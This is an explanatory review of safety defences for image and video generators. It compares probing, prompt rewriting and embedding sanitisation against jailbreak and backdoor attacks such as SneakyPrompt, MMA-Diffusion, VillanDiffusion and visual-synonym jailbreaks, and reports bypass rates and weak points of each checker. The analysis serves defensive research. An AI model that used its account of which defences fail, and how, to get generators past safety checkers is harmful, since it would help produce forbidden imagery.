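SC-Pro-o reduces the computation by making the probe pictures with a second generator that needs only one step per picture. The program feeds 16 slightly changed inputs to this second generator and runs the checker on the results. If the share of pictures the checker finds safe exceeds the threshold, the original generator makes the picture for the user. Park and colleagues used one-step versions of Stable Diffusion and SDXL, made with a distillation method called DMD2.

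Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Cross-Space Distillation* (2026) describes the approach behind one-step students of this kind. The student makes a picture from random noise in one step, and the program adds fresh noise to it, giving a noisy picture xₜ. The teacher then estimates the score of xₜ, which is the direction of change that would make it more typical of the teacher's own output. Another network, which learns continuously from the student's pictures, estimates the direction that would make xₜ more typical of the student's output. Training pushes the student's pictures along the difference:

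s_teacher(xₜ) − s_student(xₜ)

If the student produces too many pictures of one kind and too few of another, this difference pushes it to produce more of the second kind. The difference shrinks to zero when the two models produce the same range of pictures.

The student learns to match the teacher's output as a whole, not picture by picture. *Adversarial Concept Distillation for One-Step Diffusion Personalization* (2025) explains that most distillation methods aim for this because few-step models cannot easily reproduce the teacher's full denoising path. The student and teacher can therefore produce different pictures from the same prompt and latent.

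In the May version, SC-Pro-o reduced the time from 65.27 to 2.48 seconds on a V100, an older data-centre processor. That is a 26-fold reduction, although the paper describes it as 30-fold. The number of steps per picture fell from 100 to 1. The time fell by less, probably because the program still has to decode and check all 16 pictures.

Harmless users save even less time. If the 65.27 seconds cover 16 pictures, each takes about 4.1 seconds, so the 2.48 seconds can't include the final picture from the original generator. A request that passes would then take about 6.6 seconds, which is a tenth of the time full SC-Pro takes and 1.6 times as long as an unprotected request. A blocked request would take 2.48 seconds, less than the time needed to make an ordinary picture.

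SC-Pro-o also narrows the choice of generators, because it needs a suitable student. The method is "training-free" only if someone has already trained that student. In January 2025, Park and colleagues could find one-step students only for text-to-image generation, so they didn't test SC-Pro-o on image editing. The service also has to keep a second network in memory. A service that already uses a one-step generator avoids these problems, because it can probe the same model that makes the user's picture.

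### Do attacks carry over to the student?

The student has to respond to an attack in much the same way as the original generator. It probably will, because it has the same type of network and is trained to produce the same kinds of picture. It also uses the same text encoder, so an adversarial prompt enters both models as the same embedding.

Experiments on other types of model suggest that a student model distilled from a teacher can inherit the teacher's flaws. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that photographs altered to fool an image classifier fooled students distilled from that classifier more often than a student trained independently. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), the teacher was a small language model trained on text in which "tha" replaced "the", and the error spread to its student.

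Park and colleagues report that 72.08 per cent of the adversarial prompts aimed at Stable Diffusion also worked on its student, and 79.71 per cent of those aimed at SDXL. These figures show that the models react similarly, but they are not detection rates. If "worked" means that the checker passed the picture, as it does elsewhere in the paper, then a transferred attack also got past the checker on the student. SC-Pro-o catches it only if the checker flags enough of the student's other probe pictures.

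### When the student misleads the checker

Each cell in the table gives the bypass rate for the checker alone, then for SC-Pro-o with spherical probing and the January threshold of 15/16.

| Generator and checker | Harmless | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, built-in | 97.3 → 80.5% | 67.3 → 25.8% | 48.7 → 47.0% | 30.3 → 6.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, MHSC | 98.8 → 97.8% | 63.0 → 46.3% | 50.8 → 45.5% | 19.5 → 14.7% |
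| Stable Diffusion, Q16 | 91.5 → 67.5% | 72.7 → 14.8% | 83.8 → 51.8% | 82.2 → 33.7% |
| SDXL, built-in | 98.5 → 93.0% | 69.0 → 54.5% | 77.5 → 60.5% | 58.0 → 38.5% |
| SDXL, MHSC | 97.5 → 99.5% | 66.0 → 89.5% | 71.0 → 82.0% | 61.0 → 81.5% |
| SDXL, Q16 | 93.0 → 66.0% | 92.0 → 31.0% | 92.0 → 28.0% | 94.5 → 56.5% |

On Stable Diffusion with the built-in checker, SC-Pro-o stopped most SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion attacks but made almost no difference to I2P. It also blocked nearly one harmless prompt in five. The May version used a looser threshold to let more harmless prompts through. With that threshold, the bypass rate was 32.50 per cent for SneakyPrompt and 54.83 per cent for I2P. The I2P rate was worse than with the checker alone, which had a rate of 48.67 per cent.

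In SC-Pro-o, the checker runs only on the student model's pictures. If these are all mild, the request passes, even if the original generator then makes an explicit picture that the checker would have flagged. Full SC-Pro avoids this failure at the 15/16 threshold by counting the user's own picture among the probes. The failure may be especially common on I2P because many of its prompts only suggest nudity, and small differences between the two models could decide whether the picture shows it.

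The I2P increase is about 12 prompts out of 200, so some of it may be due to chance. Chance can't explain the results for SDXL with MHSC, where all three attacks passed much more often than with the checker alone. More harmless prompts passed as well, so MHSC seems to flag the SDXL student's pictures less readily, whether or not they are harmful. With the same student, Q16 flagged far more attacks, but SC-Pro-o then blocked a third of the harmless prompts. An operator therefore has to test each combination of student and checker and choose a threshold for each one.

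A student can also be less safe than its teacher. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that this is often true of few-step versions of newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Such a student would give the checker more to flag, but it might also produce unsafe pictures from harmless prompts. The same study suggests that heavily distilled models are more sensitive to small changes in the latent, so a noise scale that suits the original generator may be too large for its student.

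### Would a final check repair it?

The simplest fix is to run the checker on the finished picture before the user receives it. *SPOT* (2026), a defence that modifies unsafe prompts, includes such a check. For SC-Pro-o, the check would add very little computation, since the original generator has to make that picture anyway.

A request would then have to pass both the student's probes and the final check, so SC-Pro-o could no longer let through more attacks than the checker alone. For I2P on Stable Diffusion, the bypass rate would fall from 54.83 per cent to at most 48.67 per cent, or to about 27 per cent if the two checks were independent. Few additional harmless requests would be blocked, because the checker alone flags less than 3 per cent of harmless requests.

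The repair doesn't make a poor student useful. On SDXL with MHSC, the final check would cut SneakyPrompt's bypass rate from 89.5 per cent to at most 66 per cent, but the student's probes would contribute little to this, since they block only 10.5 per cent of the attacks. The final check would also miss any attack whose finished picture the checker wrongly passes. Park and colleagues designed probing to catch these attacks, but it can do so only if the student produces pictures that the checker flags.

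Another possibility is to keep the original generator and stop each probe early. In models such as FLUX.2, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction from noise to finished picture. Wang and colleagues use it to estimate the finished array at any point t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished result:

estimate = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on these estimates. About halfway through generation, its average F1 score was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the score of a detector that saw the finished pictures. Stopping 15 of the 16 probes halfway would reduce the computation from 16 full generations to the equivalent of about 8.5. That is much more than SC-Pro-o needs, but the probes would come from the same model as the user's picture. Wang and colleagues checked only one generation per request, so their detector has not been tested on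 probes.

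## Can random changes be made to the words themselves?

A program can randomly change the words of a prompt before the text encoder processes them, whereas SC-Pro adds noise to the embedding afterwards. The clearest evidence that changing the words protects image models comes from research on backdoors, triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. Rewording the prompt often stops a backdoor. There is much less evidence on jailbreaks, which exploit a model that nobody has tampered with. Random character edits stopped few jailbreaks in the two tests that seem to exist.

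Changing the text needs no access to the model's internals, so even a business that buys pictures from a closed service could do it. It could use several reworded prompts as probes, or replace the original prompt with one reworded version. Replacing the prompt requires only one picture, but any mistake in the rewording can affect what the user receives.

### What a harmless prompt can lose

Suppose a user asks for a watercolour of three kites over Bath, with a sign reading "Tea Room". The table gives invented but realistic examples of how four types of change could alter this prompt.

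| Change | Possible result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits, which insert, delete or swap letters | A watercolour of tree kites over Bath, with a sign reading "Tea Rom" | The count and the text on the sign |
| Synonym replacement, which exchanges single words | A watercolour of three kites over Tub, with a notice reading "Tea Chamber" | The city and the text on the sign |
| Paraphrase, in which a language model rewrites the sentence | A soft painting of kites above an English city, with a sign for a tea room | The count, the city, the medium and the exact text |
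| Translation into Spanish and back | A watercolour of three comets over Bath, with a sign reading "Tea Lounge" | The kites and the text on the sign |

The comets appear because the Spanish word "cometas" can mean either kites or comets, and a translation program may pick the wrong meaning when translating back into English.

A developer could reduce such damage by leaving numbers, names and quoted text alone. But an attacker who knew this could put adversarial wording inside quotation marks, where the defence would not change it.

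### How a backdoor differs from a jailbreak

An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a model so that a particular word, phrase or character makes it produce a picture of the attacker's choice. The attacker then publishes the model, for example on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Stable Diffusion that drew Chow Chow dogs when a prompt contained "beautiful car".

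Rewording can protect a user who is the victim of a backdoor. If they ask for a beautiful car and get a dog, a change that removes the backdoor's trigger and keeps the meaning gives them the car. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and if their prompt describes a forbidden scene, a change that keeps the meaning still gives them that scene.

A backdoor's victim also has no reason to work against the defence, whereas a jailbreaker can see that a request has failed, change the wording and try again.

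### Random edits against backdoors

Chew and colleagues' 2024 defence changes the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. It can make four kinds of change:

- It replaces non-Latin characters with Latin letters that look similar.
- It translates part of the prompt into another language, so that "white cat" may become "white gato". It does not translate the words back.
- It replaces words with close synonyms.
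- It randomly inserts, deletes or swaps letters.

The researchers tested it on three backdoor attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Rickrolling alters the text encoder, and its trigger is a foreign character that resembles the letter "o". VillanDiffusion alters the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. The third attack misuses Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new concept from a few pictures.

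The table shows how often CLIP, used as a judge, recognised the attacker's target in the picture. It also shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on 3,000 harmless captions of faces. FID measures picture quality, and lower is better.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, without → with defence | FID, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two characters resembling "o" | 100 → 0% | 41.36 → 31.25 |
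| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99 → 28% | 28.92 → 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100 → 30% | 38.67 → 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100 → 0% | 37.97 → 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | The letter V in square brackets | 100 → 0% | 41.85 → 31.07 |

The Rickrolling result is weak evidence about random changes, because replacing lookalike characters removes the trigger every time. The replacement would also garble some harmless prompts, such as those with Armenian words. The results for "beautiful car" are better evidence, because misspelling the phrase as "beautful car" was enough to bring back the car.

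Chew and colleagues explain this by where phrases lie in the text encoder's embedding space. After the Textual Inversion attack, "beautiful car" had moved close to "chow chow", while variants such as "beautiful automobile" had not. VillanDiffusion does not change the text encoder, so they attribute the effect on that attack to cross-attention. The trigger normally dominates cross-attention across the picture, and the edits prevent this.

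Chew and colleagues also chose different settings for different attacks. Against Rickrolling, the defence changed half the words and limited how far their meaning could shift, while against "latte coffee" it changed every word with no such limit. An operator who doesn't know which backdoor a model contains could not choose settings this way. Chew and colleagues thought a single group of settings was feasible but left finding one to future work. None of the settings they list use translation, and only those for "mignneko" use synonym replacement, so most of the evidence concerns character edits.

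The fall in FID does not show that harmless users got what they asked for. FID compares the features that a trained network extracts from generated and real pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets of pictures, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The calculation does not use the captions, so if the defence changed "three kites" to "three comets" in a prompt, a realistic picture of comets might hardly affect the score.

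### Replacing words with things that look alike

In a second paper, *PEPPER*, members of the same group (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in meaning are often not enough. They describe a model with a backdoor that turned "beautiful cat" into a zebra. The zebra still appeared when they wrote "pretty neko", using the Japanese word for cat. A backdoor can affect many related phrases, so switching to a close synonym may not avoid it.

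PEPPER therefore looks for phrases that differ in meaning but produce similar pictures, such as "beige beverage" for a latte. The language model GPT-4.1 rewrites the caption this way, makes it slightly longer and adds unobtrusive details. The rewriting is guided, so it is less random than the edits in the 2024 paper.

The added details are meant to weaken the trigger through cross-attention. For each position in the picture, the attention weights on the text tokens add up to 1. If all tokens got equal attention, a one-token trigger's share would fall from 20 per cent in a five-token prompt to 5 per cent in a twenty-token one. This explanation is only rough, because Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens and a planted trigger may attract far more than an equal share.

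Chew and colleagues tested short prompts of the form "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts based on 100 ordinary picture captions. The table shows attack success, measured with CLIP. EvilEdit is another attack on the U-Net.

| Attack and trigger | Short prompts, without → with PEPPER | Long prompts, without → with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, first character | 100 → 0% | 50 → 0% |
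| Rickrolling, second character | 100 → 0% | 67 → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97 → 100% | 100 → 81% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56 → 0% | 43 → 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, V in brackets | 100 → 10% | 50 → 17% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100 → 0% | 30 → 0% |
| Textual Inversion, V in brackets | 100 → 1% | 21 → 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100 → 32% | 2 → 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100 → 1% | 0 → 1% |

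Most attacks were already much weaker in long prompts, which supports the idea of adding details. EvilEdit hardly worked in long prompts even without PEPPER, so tests on them don't measure PEPPER's effect on that attack. On short prompts, PEPPER stopped seven of the nine triggers at least 90 per cent of the time. It failed completely against "latte coffee", probably because a wide range of coffee-like descriptions also set off the attack.

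The results were similar when Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, replaced GPT-4.1. CLIP, the judge, agreed with the majority of three people on 99 per cent of 200 pictures, which suggests it is reliable. But all of these pictures came from PEPPER, and few can have contained the attacker's target, so the check gives little evidence of how well CLIP recognises successful attacks.

A comparison on short prompts containing "mb pen" shows how PEPPER differs from simpler rewording. GPT-4o served as a second judge.

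| Defence | Attack success, CLIP | Attack success, GPT-4o | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.05 |
| Synonym replacement, three rates | 100% | 100% | 21.95–48.61 |
| Plain paraphrase | 100% | 99% | 11.19 |
| Random edits (2024 method) | 63% | 32% | 85.11 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 37.95 |

Synonyms and paraphrases may have failed partly because "mb" is not an ordinary word. A program would find no synonym for it, and a careful paraphraser might keep it as a name. The random edits broke the trigger in many cases but greatly reduced picture quality. Chew and colleagues suggest that these edits can change one object into another, such as a cat into a car or a pen into a pan.

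### What PEPPER does to harmless prompts

PEPPER also makes pictures from harmless captions less like the reference pictures. For the long prompts, FID started between 23 and 32 and rose by 8 to 10 points in all nine cases. For the short prompts, it fell by 5 points in one case and rose by 6 to 29 in the others. Chew and colleagues attribute the large rises on short prompts to minor differences in style, since a request for "a photo of a beautiful car" leaves most of the picture unspecified.

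The rewritten captions changed more than style. A beautiful car became a metallic chariot, and a stone tower with windows became a granite pillar with arched glass openings. GPT-4.1 turned "a photo of sks" into a description of sporting rifles and boxes of ammunition, apparently because SKS is also the name of a rifle. A caption about a person on a bed became one about a wooden workstation near some windows, unless the paper's table pairs the wrong texts. Chew and colleagues did not measure how often names, counts or words on signs survive. PEPPER deliberately avoids the user's vocabulary, so proper names seem especially at risk.

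Combining PEPPER with a detector may be safer. One candidate is UFID, which makes small changes to the input and looks for pictures that stay unusually similar. This is almost the reverse of SC-Pro, which relies on an attack becoming visible when the input changes. A backdoor that takes over the entire picture gives much the same result every time, so UFID works well against VillanDiffusion but less well when the trigger changes only part of the picture. With PEPPER and UFID combined, CLIP found the attacker's target in at most 9 per cent of long prompts for any trigger, including "latte coffee". On short prompts, GPT-4o never found the target, but CLIP still found it in 30 per cent of cases for "beautiful cat".

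Newer backdoors may be harder to avoid by rewording. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plant a trigger that responds to a region of meaning instead of particular words. Differently worded prompts with the same meaning all activate it, and the researchers report a success rate of 100 per cent. To avoid the trigger, PEPPER would have to change the prompt's meaning enough to leave that region, which makes it harder to keep the picture the user wanted.

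There are also few independent tests of these methods. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares its own defence with four others, including UFID, but not with PEPPER or the random edits.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

An optimised string, like a planted trigger, may depend on its exact wording. Character edits are the most likely of the four changes to break such a string. Synonym replacement could miss it altogether, because many adversarial prompts use invented words that have no synonyms. A translation program may copy these words unchanged. A paraphrase could remove them, but it could also put their meaning into plain language, as Vicuna did with many GCG prompts.

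Even if rewording breaks the string, the rest of the prompt may still describe the forbidden scene, so the picture may still be unsafe. Reworded probes would then depend on the checker detecting that scene, as SC-Pro's probes do.

Meaning-based jailbreaks are the hardest for rewording to stop. If a prompt plainly describes a harmful scene, a faithful paraphrase describes the same scene, and a better paraphraser preserves it more reliably. Checking several paraphrases of a prompt might still catch some of these jailbreaks. But if a paraphrase replaces the prompt and no check follows, the user receives the harmful picture.

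PEPPER could even make a jailbreak more effective. Chew and colleagues borrowed its central idea from an attack that describes forbidden content by naming harmless things that look the same. *AEGIS* (2026) treats such attacks as a class of their own, which its subtitle calls "Visual Synonym Jailbreaks". If PEPPER rewrote an openly violent prompt in this way, the new text might pass a word filter and still produce a violent picture. A developer who used PEPPER would therefore need to filter the original text before rewriting it and check the finished picture as well.

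### Direct tests on image jailbreaks

Both tests on jailbreaks come from papers that present new attacks, and both use SmoothLLM's three types of character edit. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) adapted SmoothLLM to Stable Diffusion v1.4 by using the built-in checker to judge the pictures from the altered prompts. The attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 88 and 94 per cent, depending on the type of edit. *OrchJail* (2026) tested GenArtist, a system in which a language model plans a picture and calls several image tools to make it. The attack's success rate fell from 72.6 per cent to between 69.0 and 70.9 per cent.

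These results are not directly comparable with SC-Pro's, because Park and colleagues tested finished prompts, while these attacks could keep searching with the defence in place. The results therefore measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, and many individual prompts may have failed along the way. In the Stable Diffusion test, the average number of attempts rose from 7 to between 12 and 14.

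Both attacks also produce readable sentences, which contain little odd wording for character edits to break. *DiSCO* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, notes that other recent attacks use language models to write fluent text that is hard to flag. The edits might work better against the invented words in SneakyPrompt's prompts, but neither study tested this.

The voting rule may also have weakened the defence in the GenArtist test, where the majority of the altered prompts decided the outcome. Suppose the checker flags 30 per cent of the altered copies of an attack, independently of one another. With 15 copies, the attack would pass a majority vote 95 per cent of the time. It would pass SC-Pro's strict rule only about 0.5 per cent of the time, but that rule could also cause more false refusals if the edits changed what harmless prompts describe.

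Neither study reports how many harmless prompts the system blocked because of the edits. No published study seems to have tested random synonym replacement, or translation into another language and back, against image jailbreaks.

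## Can a prompt be rewritten into a safe one?

Rewriting stops many harmful prompts from producing harmful pictures, but no published method stops all of them. The effect of rewriting on harmless requests is less certain, because the usual measures of quality can miss a lost detail or a changed subject.

Random edits and ordinary paraphrases change a prompt without regard to what makes it harmful. A deliberate rewriter has to identify the harm, remove it and keep the rest. Suppose a user asks for a naked woman reading by a window, in the style of a 1970s magazine. A good rewrite would clothe the woman and keep the book, the window and the style. A rewriter that removes too much might return an empty room. It might also mistake a harmless request for a harmful one and alter it, an error similar to a false refusal.

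### Measuring what a rewrite keeps

Most studies of rewriting measure harm with NudeNet, which detects body parts in pictures. For harmless requests, they usually report FID and a CLIP score.

FID, which the backdoor studies also used, measures realism without regard to the prompt, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt:

CLIP score = 100 · cos(picture embedding, prompt embedding)

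CLIP produces both embeddings, and a higher score is better. Some papers leave out the factor of 100.

The CLIP score should fall if a request for kites produces a bus, but because it reduces the whole match to one number, a picture with two kites might score almost the same as one with the three requested. Neither measure accounts for why the user wanted the picture. If a rewriter turns a poster warning about drugs into a cheerful street scene, the result can look realistic and match the rewritten text. The CLIP score therefore depends on whether researchers compare the picture with the user's prompt or with its replacement.

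Rare failures are also hard to see in an average. Suppose 2 per cent of pictures no longer show the requested subject, and their CLIP scores fall from 26 to 13. The average falls by only 0.26, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs in some of these studies.

### Editing the prompt embedding

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptSan, which changes the prompt's embedding but not its words. A small text classifier first estimates the probability that the embedding is harmful. If that probability is below a threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

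Otherwise, the first version, PromptSan-Modify, computes the loss

L = −log(1 − p)

which rises as the classifier becomes more confident of harm. The program measures how strongly each token's vector affects this loss and selects the most influential tokens. It then moves their vectors in the direction that lowers the loss, over ten small steps:

e ← e − η · ∇L

Here e is a token's vector, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, and η sets the step size. SC-Pro moves the embedding in random directions to test what the generator produces, whereas PromptSan moves it in a chosen direction and returns the resulting image.

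A lower harm score doesn't guarantee a safer picture, because the program searches for an embedding that a small classifier accepts, much as an attacker does. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can still be harmful after its text passes the classifier.

The second version, PromptSan-Suffix, therefore uses pictures during training. The program starts with a suffix of 20 random vectors, appends it to harmful prompts and generates pictures. It uses an image classifier to find the ten vectors that most affect the harm in the pictures, then adjusts those ten using the text classifier. The generator does not change. After training, the program adds the suffix to any prompt that the text classifier flags, with different suffixes for different kinds of harm.

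The timing of the change also matters. In a test with 100 denoising steps, Xie and colleagues got the best balance by introducing the change after the first 20. When they introduced it earlier, the picture lost some detail, and when they introduced it after the first 40, it was too weak to remove the nudity.

Both versions of PromptSan need access to the text encoder's output, and training the suffix also requires gradients through the generator. An operator could use the method on an open model, but a customer of a closed service could not.

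The main safety test used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the 4,703 human-written prompts in I2P. The table gives the number of body parts that NudeNet detected.

| Body parts detected | No defence | PromptSan-Modify | PromptSan-Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 289 | 19 | 9 |
| Genitals | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 295 | 18 | 25 |
| Buttocks and male breasts | 53 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 659 | 43 | 38 |

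These are large reductions, although nearly half of the original detections were of armpits, bellies or feet. The test provides little evidence about optimised adversarial prompts, whose odd wording might also mislead the text classifier.

Editing every token left 71 detections, compared with 43 when the program edited only the most influential ones. Combining modification with the suffix did not help. Modifying the prompt first left 47 detections, while adding the suffix first left 201. Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix misled the text classifier and so disrupted the later modification. Their written algorithm for the suffix-first order also omits the suffix when it generates the final picture. If the code did the same, that could explain much of the poor result.

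On 30,000 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, PromptSan had an FID of 15.16 and a CLIP score of 30.70. Five other defences scored between 13.42 and 20.92 on FID and between 29.41 and 31.29 on CLIP. The comparison omits undefended Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't show how much PromptSan reduced image quality. PromptSan changes only the prompts its classifier flags, and it probably flags few COCO captions, so the scores may mainly reflect pictures from unchanged prompts.

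### Rewriting the words with a language model

VALOR rewrites the text itself. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, designed it to detect a problem, rewrite the prompt and verify the result:

1. A word filter looks for terms on a blocked list.
2. A text encoder compares the prompt with a list of unsafe phrases and flags it if the cosine similarity to any of them is too high.
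3. A second comparison looks for combinations that are acceptable separately but not together. For instance, it flags a prompt that is close both to a sensitive place, such as a parliament, and to an unsuitable act, such as pole dancing.
4. A grammar parser looks for prohibitions. An image generator may respond to "naked running is forbidden" with a naked runner, because it can't easily draw the idea of forbidding.
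5. If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, with instructions that depend on the type of problem.
6. The system checks the new text before using it.
7. An image checker examines the finished picture. If the picture is unsafe, the system adds a request for a respectful illustration style and generates another.

VALOR needs no access to the generator's internals, so it could run in front of a closed service. It doesn't need training either, although someone has to write the lists and set the thresholds. The language model added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

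Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on four generators with the sexual prompts from I2P. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote the prompts, the share of safe images rose from 67.9 to 92.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 78.7 to 99.3 per cent on SDXL, from 72.2 to 98.0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and from 93.7 to 100 per cent on PixArt-α. VALOR also removed at least 98 per cent of the harmful content on four sets of adversarial prompts, including SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion.

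In a test of prohibitions and other misleading wording, the smallest of the four language models, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed about a third of the harmful cases. The other three each missed at most 8 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the detection stage contributes, using prompts that combine ordinary things in unacceptable ways. They classed about 63 per cent of these prompts as unsafe.

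| Version | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Pictures labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Rewrite every prompt | 0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Full VALOR | 11.2% | 6.5% | 96.8% |

Rewriting everything produced about as many safe pictures as the full system. The main benefit of detection was that most harmless prompts reached the generator unchanged. (In the main results, the same pair of models flagged no harmless prompts on this task, a difference that the paper does not explain.)

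The last column is a weak measure of success here because more than nine in ten pictures counted as safe without any defence, even though most of the prompts were unsafe by design. A tool that checks images for nudity or gore will pass a clothed pole dancer in a parliament, so its results can't show whether VALOR corrected the problem.

On harmless COCO captions, VALOR had the same CLIP score as plain Stable Diffusion v1.4 (24.65) and a slightly better FID (15.89 instead of 17.04). Identical CLIP scores would be expected if VALOR left nearly all the captions unchanged. The paper's text gives 27.69 as the CLIP score for harmless pictures, but its results table lists that value under the sexual I2P prompts.

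COCO captions are therefore a poor test of how VALOR rewrites the harmless prompts it does flag. VALOR instructs the language model never to use words such as "blood", "drug" or "zombie" and to prefer neutral language or fantasy metaphors, so it could rewrite a flagged request for a blood donation poster without mentioning blood. A better test would be to rewrite harmless prompts that sound risky, such as those in OVERT, and ask people whether the rewritten prompts would still give them what they wanted.

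### Searching for a safer ending

DiSCO, first released in August 2026, checks for harm in the generated picture rather than in the text of the prompt. When a detector flags a picture, DiSCO searches for words to add to the prompt so that the next picture is safer. It keeps the original words, including any that describe forbidden content.

To prepare, an operator generates pictures from I2P prompts and has people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe examples. Even after the researchers set aside pictures that someone had marked as uncertain, three annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the rest.

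During the search, the language model Llama 3 8B proposes four possible next tokens. The generator makes a rough picture from each extended prompt, using only four denoising steps, and CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding. The program then computes

J = ½ · (average similarity to safe examples) − ½ · (average similarity to unsafe examples)

using eight randomly chosen examples of each kind. It keeps the four best versions, proposes four more tokens for each, and repeats the process until the suffix has 12 tokens. The first round needs 4 rough pictures and each of the other 11 needs 16, which makes 180 in all. The version with the highest J supplies the prompt for the final picture.

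The search needs only prompts and pictures, so it is a black-box method. Its speed depends on the rough pictures, but a closed service may not let customers choose the number of denoising steps, so they might have to pay for 180 full pictures.

The researchers tested eight systems against four attacks, including MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. Four systems were undefended generators, and the other four were Stable Diffusion v1.4 with different defences. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE steer generation, while RECE and ESD alter the network to erase a concept. The table shows averages across the four attacks. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet flags the final picture. The CLIP scores are for 100 harmless COCO captions, with DiSCO applied to each.

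| System | Attack success, without → with DiSCO | CLIP score, without → with DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 67.1 → 46.2% | 26.5 → 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7 → 28.1% | 26.2 → 25.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9 → 9.8% | 26.4 → 25.4 |
| FLUX | 40.7 → 22.1% | 26.4 → 24.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 40.7 → 23.0% | 24.5 → 22.7 |
| SAFREE | 28.3 → 12.6% | 25.7 → 24.2 |
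| RECE | 12.7 → 4.0% | 25.7 → 24.9 |
| ESD | 11.7 → 4.8% | 25.7 → 24.1 |

*DiSCO* reports that average attack success across all eight systems fell from 32.9 to 18.8 per cent. But NudeNet both triggers the search and scores the result, so it flags every picture counted in the remaining 18.8 per cent, and an operator could block them all by running it once more. The figure is therefore how often the search fails to find an acceptable replacement. DiSCO's advantage over a plain filter is that more users receive a picture instead of a refusal.

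If NudeNet wrongly passes a forbidden picture, DiSCO never starts its search, and the evaluation counts the picture as safe. SC-Pro is meant to catch these pictures, so the bypass rates for probing and the success rates here measure different things.

DiSCO's search also accounts for less of the improvement than the averages suggest. The researchers took 340 attack prompts whose first picture from Stable Diffusion v1.4 had been flagged by NudeNet. With a random suffix, 73.2 per cent of the prompts still gave a flagged picture, compared with 63.1 per cent with DiSCO's suffix. Adding a random suffix and generating again therefore cleared about 27 per cent of the prompts, and the search cleared a further 10 per cent. Generating again from the unchanged prompt would show how much of that 27 per cent comes from the added text.

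The CLIP scores for harmless captions fell by about 5 per cent on average. The effect on ordinary users is smaller, because DiSCO normally leaves a prompt alone if its first picture passes. When DiSCO does change a prompt, the suffix can dominate the picture, which may then be safe but no longer show what the prompt described. The suffix sometimes introduced subjects that are common in training data, such as the cartoon Minions. One suffix, added to an attack prompt that described a person, specified a scene with no people and "copy space", the blank area that designers leave for text.

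On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DiSCO added 72 seconds to the usual 2.8 when a prompt was flagged. If the detector flagged 1 prompt in 100, the average would be about 3.5 seconds per request. Probing with 16 pictures would take about 44 seconds for every request that passes. DiSCO is faster on average because it does the extra computation only for prompts that have already produced a flagged picture.

### Reasoning about risk in video prompts

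Text-to-video generators have the same problem, with the complication that forbidden content may appear in only a few frames. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a prompt rewriter with a checker for the finished video.

The rewriter is a language model that can also interpret pictures, and it works in four stages. It first explains what the prompt says and what the user may intend. Next, it lists the risky elements and suggests a fix for each. It then rewrites the prompt by removing those elements, replacing them or making them more abstract. Finally, it checks the new prompt for remaining risk.

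Liang and colleagues found that abstract safety instructions were not enough for some models. T2VShield therefore retrieves harmful examples similar to the prompt from a collection of 717, along with their closest matches among 143 harmless ones. These pairs show the language model how a dangerous description differs from an acceptable one.

The output checker examines the whole video, then clips of about 15 and about 5 frames. If it finds a violation in any segment, it rejects the entire video. Neither part of T2VShield needs access to the generator's internals, so Liang and colleagues could test it on commercial services.

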